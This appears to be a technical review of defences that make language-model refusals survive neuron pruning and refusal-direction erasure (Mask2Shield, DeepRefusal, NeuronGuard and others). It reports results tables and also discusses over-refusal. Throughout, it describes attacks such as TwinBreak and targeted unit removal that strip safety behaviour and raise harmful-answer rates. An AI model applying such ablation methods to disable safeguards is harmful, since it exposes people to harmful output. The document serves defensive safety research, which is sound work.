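Training starts with a search for the units to switch off. The original model processes harmful and harmless prompts, and simple classifiers learn to distinguish the two groups using the activations in each layer's feed-forward part. The units that most strongly indicate a harmful prompt form the mask. In three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the mask contained between 2,548 and 3,926 units.

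Each training step uses one harmful and one harmless prompt. On the harmful prompt, software sets the masked units to zero for the first 50 tokens of the answer, and the model has to produce a refusal without them. On the harmless prompt, every unit works normally. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, has already written an answer to this prompt, and the model in training has to assign similar probabilities to the words of that answer. The combined loss is

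loss = 5 L_refuse + 0.5 L_teacher

L_refuse is the average of −log p over the tokens of the refusal, where p is the probability that the masked model gives each token. L_teacher is the KL divergence between the teacher's token probabilities and those of the model in training, averaged over the tokens of the harmless answer.

Suppose the mask lowers the probability of each refusal token to 2%. L_refuse is then 3.9 and adds 19.6 to the total. If training raises the probability to 80%, its contribution drops to 1.1. L_teacher starts at zero because the model begins as an exact copy of the teacher, and it grows only if refusal training changes the model's answers to harmless requests. If the teacher splits its probability 70 to 30 between two words and the trained model splits it evenly, L_teacher is 0.08 for that token and adds 0.04 to the total.

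A unit held at zero contributes nothing to the answer, so the masked tokens provide no signal for changing its weights. The remaining units have to learn the refusal. The masked units' weights can still change on harmless prompts. The main runs used 600 pairs of prompts, and most finished within an hour on one graphics card.

### Searching the trained model again

To test each trained model, *Mask2Shield* searched it again for safety-related units with a different selection rule, removed the units it found, and then gave the model 313 harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 was the main judge of the responses. Reusing the training mask would only have repeated the conditions of training, and a model could have passed that test by moving its refusals to another small group of units, which a new search can find.

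The table shows nine of the ten models before and after training. The middle columns count harmful answers out of 313.

| Model | Harmful answers, all units present | Harmful answers, units removed | School maths problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60 → 0 | 253 → 2 | 52.3 → 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66 → 1 | 260 → 4 | 59.7 → 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 6 | 279 → 35 | 73.6 → 79.4 |
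| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 → 1 | 270 → 44 | 79.2 → 79.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 → 1 | 265 → 4 | 33.3 → 31.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 → 0 | 236 → 7 | 63.9 → 61.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 → 1 | 261 → 1 | 78.2 → 79.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 → 0 | 210 → 30 | 33.2 → 26.5 |
| Phi-4 | 1 → 1 | 273 → 1 | 90.2 → 88.3 |

The tenth model, a small DeepSeek reasoning model, went from 80 harmful answers to 36. Across all ten models, the number of harmful answers per model fell from 80–279 to 1–44. Size doesn't explain the differences, since Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-14B are about equally large but ended at 1 and 44, respectively.

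The choice of mask matters more than the extra refusal training. With the same training but no mask, three of the models still gave 220, 120 and 225 harmful answers after removal. A random mask of the same size reduced these counts only slightly, to 209, 103 and 217, while the chosen mask reduced them to 2, 7 and 4.

Without the teacher term, the three models gave almost no harmful answers, but refusal phrases appeared in 73, 45 and 27 of 100 answers to school maths problems. Adding the term eliminated those phrases. Gemma still lost the most from the training, dropping almost seven points on maths, while most of the Qwen models improved. Maths problems are an easy test of over-refusal, though, and *Mask2Shield* reports no test on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

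### Another procedure, and heavier removal

TwinBreak, an existing attack, uses a different rule to find safety-related units and removes them over five rounds. *Mask2Shield* trained four more models without any of TwinBreak's prompts, then ran the attack on them. These are the attack success rates on 100 held-out harmful prompts after the fifth round. The figures for the original models come from the TwinBreak paper.

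| Model | Original (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 89 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 89 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94 | 0 |

On another set of requests, Gemma 2 scored as more harmful after training, which conflicts with its other results. With every unit in place, a judge that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1 gave the trained model an average of 0.26, compared with 0.006 for the original. The score stayed almost constant through all five rounds. Llama Guard found almost nothing harmful in the trained model's answers on three other test sets, so the training may have changed the wording of its refusals in a way that makes this judge score them too high. Checking this would require reading the answers.

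To test how much a trained model can lose before it stops refusing, *Mask2Shield* removed growing shares of the feed-forward units from the trained Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most closely linked to safety. For comparison, it also removed equal numbers of random units. In this test, a different classifier judged harm, and a small language model judged whether each answer was coherent.

| Units removed | Harmful answers, targeted removal | Harmful answers, random removal | Coherent answers, targeted removal |
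|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 1 | 313 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 | 313 |
| 2% | 11 | 2 | 313 |
| 5% | 18 | 2 | 213 |
| 10% | 16 | 2 | 0 |

At 2% removal, every answer was coherent and 11 were harmful, compared with 2 after random removal. So refusal still depends more on some units than on others, but removing those units no longer brings back many harmful answers. At 5%, about a third of the answers were incoherent, and at 10% all of them were. If that last count is right, the 16 answers classified as harmful at 10% are errors by the harm classifier. The original model wasn't part of this test, so we can't tell whether the training changed the removal level at which answers become incoherent.

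### A possible shortcut

Training runs every harmful prompt with some units switched off and every harmless prompt with all units on. The model could therefore satisfy both parts of the loss by learning to refuse whenever units are off. The accuracy figures come from models with all units on, so they can't rule this out.

The shortcut would hardly matter against an attacker who deliberately removes the units, since a model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers. It would matter a great deal to a developer who prunes a model to save memory and still wants it to answer ordinary questions. Applying the mask to some harmless prompts during training as well would fix this. *Mask2Shield* also did not test ordinary pruning methods such as Wanda, so its results show resistance to small, targeted removals but are not evidence about compression.

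### Freezing safety neurons

*SafeNeuron* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also aims to protect refusals against neuron pruning by building in redundancy. The method identifies safety-related neurons and freezes them while training the model on preferred and rejected answers, so that other neurons have to learn the same task.

Freezing neurons has a weakness compared with masking them. A frozen neuron can't change, but it still contributes to the answer, while a masked neuron doesn't. If the frozen neurons already produce a refusal, the loss is low and training does little to teach the rest of the network to refuse.

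The published figures fit this explanation. After targeted removal, SafeNeuron models gave 20 to 270 harmful answers out of 313, about 108 on average, while none of the models trained with masks gave more than 44. But *Mask2Shield* copied the SafeNeuron figures from the original paper instead of repeating the training. The copied maths accuracy for the DeepSeek model is 17%, compared with 72% for the version trained with masks. Safety training is unlikely to account for a gap that large, so the two research groups probably tested the model under different conditions.

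The benefit of freezing also varies between models. In Qwen2.5-14B, preference training alone left 255 harmful answers after removal, and freezing reduced this to 56. In Gemma-7B, preference training left 23 with or without freezing, compared with 30 for masking.

SN-Tune, from *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), takes the opposite approach and trains only the safety neurons. After targeted removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained this way gave 252 harmful answers, compared with 253 for the original model. One would expect this, because SN-Tune strengthens the same units that the removal targets. Shi and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes safety neurons in a VLM, may have the same weakness.

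### Suppressing the refusal direction

DeepRefusal, the method that Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, propose, switches off a direction instead of individual units. It uses the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, computed once before training. During training, it changes an activation x at a given layer and token to

x′ = x − QM (r̂ · x) r̂

Without Q and M, this formula would erase the refusal direction r̂ at every position. Q is randomly 1 or 0 for each layer, and M is randomly 1 or 0 for each token in that layer. The formula erases the direction only where both are 1. Each is 1 with a probability of 0.5, so this happens at about a quarter of the positions, and the model can't rely on finding the direction at any particular one. Some examples also begin the answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text, after which the model must refuse.

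Unlike masked training, DeepRefusal also suppresses the direction on harmless prompts, so its absence doesn't indicate that the model should refuse. The method can still increase over-refusal. Llama-3-8B refused 28.5% of a set of harmless requests with a suppression probability of 0.5 and 49.5% with a probability of 1, compared with 20.0% when training suppressed nothing. Lowering the probability doesn't solve this, because at 0.3 the model still gave harmful answers 73.5% of the time after the direction was erased.

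DeepRefusal protects against the erasure of a refusal direction and against many jailbreak prompts, but Xie and colleagues did not test it against the removal of units. With the direction erased, the original Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 92.5% of the time, and the trained version 0.2% of the time. In the trained Llama-2-7B, erasing the direction found in the original model produced no harmful answers, but erasing a direction computed from the trained model produced them 36.9% of the time. This is another reason to search for the direction again after training.

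In each of ten training rounds, Coalson and Hong search again for a direction that currently controls refusal, erase it along with all the earlier ones, and train the model to refuse without any of them. In Llama-3-8B, erasing all ten directions after training raised the attack success rate from 0% to only 1%. When each round erased only the newest direction, erasing all ten after training raised the rate to 97%, presumably because the model could still use the earlier directions to refuse during training.

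The last five of the ten directions were barely active on harmful prompts, so the model doesn't gain ten equally useful backups. Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught a form of refusal that a search for directions can't find. Llama-3-8B trained with their method also answered more harmless prompts that sound dangerous than the DeepRefusal version did (92% of 50, compared with 70%).

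Both studies used only text models. Xie and colleagues leave multimodal models to future work because their method would first need refusal directions that hold for images. The text-derived directions of D'Incà and colleagues needed a correction for what all images share, and a version of DeepRefusal for VLMs would probably need it too:

x′ = x − QM (r̂ · (x − m)) r̂

where m is the average activation for neutral images. This removes only what sets a picture apart from a neutral one. The original formula would also remove whatever all pictures have in common along that direction, and the model might learn to respond to that oddity.

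### A test on a vision-language model

Wang and colleagues report SafeNeuron experiments "across models and modalities", so freezing has had some testing beyond text. Masked training has had one test on a VLM, by Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*. Their method zeroes the 5% of neurons in each layer that best predict a harmful prompt, and searches for them again every 200 training steps. The safety loss for a harmful prompt has three parts:

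loss = L_normal + L_masked + KL(masked ‖ normal)

L_normal is the loss on a fixed refusal with the selected neurons active, and L_masked is the loss on the same refusal with them switched off. The KL term keeps the word probabilities in the two cases close. The model learns an ordinary task at the same time. When the safety and task updates conflict, the method picks one at random and removes the part that conflicts with the other.

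For the VLM test, Gao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The ordinary task was to judge whether sentences from film reviews, shown as images, were positive or negative. They then removed safety neurons and measured the percentage of harmful answers to two kinds of input.

| Training | Harmful requests shown as images of text | Sexual images | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 99 | 96 | 93 |
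| SafeNeuron | 37 | 44 | 86 |
| NeuronGuard | 2 | 1 | 89 |

The experiment can't distinguish a model that robustly refuses harmful requests from one that refuses nearly everything, even though the scores look excellent. Film reviews are the only harmless requests in the training loss or the test, so a model that classified them and declined everything else would get the same scores. Gao and colleagues also don't specify whether the neurons they zeroed were in the image encoder, the projector or the backbone.

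Another reason for doubt comes from their text-only experiments on a Llama model, where masked refusal training without the KL term left an attack success rate of 78%, worse than the 71% from refusal training with no mask. *Mask2Shield* uses no KL term on harmful prompts either, yet it reduced harmful answers to a handful in most models. Differences between the set-ups may explain the conflict (Gao and colleagues train adapters, for instance, and teach a new task at the same time), but nobody has investigated this.

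The repeated search seems to help in this set-up. Replacing it with SafeNeuron's one-time selection raised the attack success rate from 4% to 29%. Searching every 50 steps instead of every 200 lowered the rate to 1% but took three times as long.

Gao and colleagues also offer a proof that their method lowers an upper bound on the attack success rate. If each of s safety neurons gives an attacker an independent chance α of success, the chance that at least one works is

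1 − (1 − α)ˢ

With ten neurons and a chance of 10% each, this comes to 65%. If the mask covers eight of them, only two remain and the figure drops to 19%. But the proof assumes that the eight neurons stay at zero, and the released model has them switched on again, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

### Masking the encoder, the projector or the exit layer

No one appears to have published refusal training that deliberately masks a VLM's image encoder or projector, or that combines such a mask with a changing exit layer. D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2026) do something partly similar in *Safe Vision-Language Models via Unsafe Weights Manipulation*, where they edit weights linked to unsafe content. But their method involves no training, and they aim to change how a model represents unsafe content, not to make its refusals survive damage.

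The backbone would be the easiest place to start, because the *Mask2Shield* procedure could run there almost unchanged on requests with pictures attached. That might be enough for harmful written requests, but for harmful pictures there would be few neurons to switch off, since Li and colleagues found at most nine per model that individually affected such refusals. Masking more units without a good way to choose them is unlikely to help, because the random masks in *Mask2Shield* gave almost no protection in the two Qwen models. Suppressing a group of directions might work better for pictures.

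Masking has a different effect in the encoder and the projector. The CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 never learned to refuse, so a search there would find units that help to recognize weapons or drugs, and switching them off would hide the danger from the backbone. If the written question is harmless, the model could then lower its loss only by refusing pictures in general. Training would have to pair the masked encoder mainly with written requests that are clearly harmful without the picture. It would also need harmless requests under the same mask, or the model would learn to treat a damaged picture as a reason to refuse.

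Training can vary the exit layer, as L-PPO does, though it can't switch that layer off like a unit. The teacher would be a useful addition to L-PPO. It could answer each harmless question using the picture from the default layer, while the model in training received the same picture from an earlier exit and learned to match the teacher's answer. This makes sense at exits where the picture is still readable. At layer 4 of LLaVA-1.5, it would teach the model to describe things it can't see, so the answer to copy there should say that the picture is unclear.
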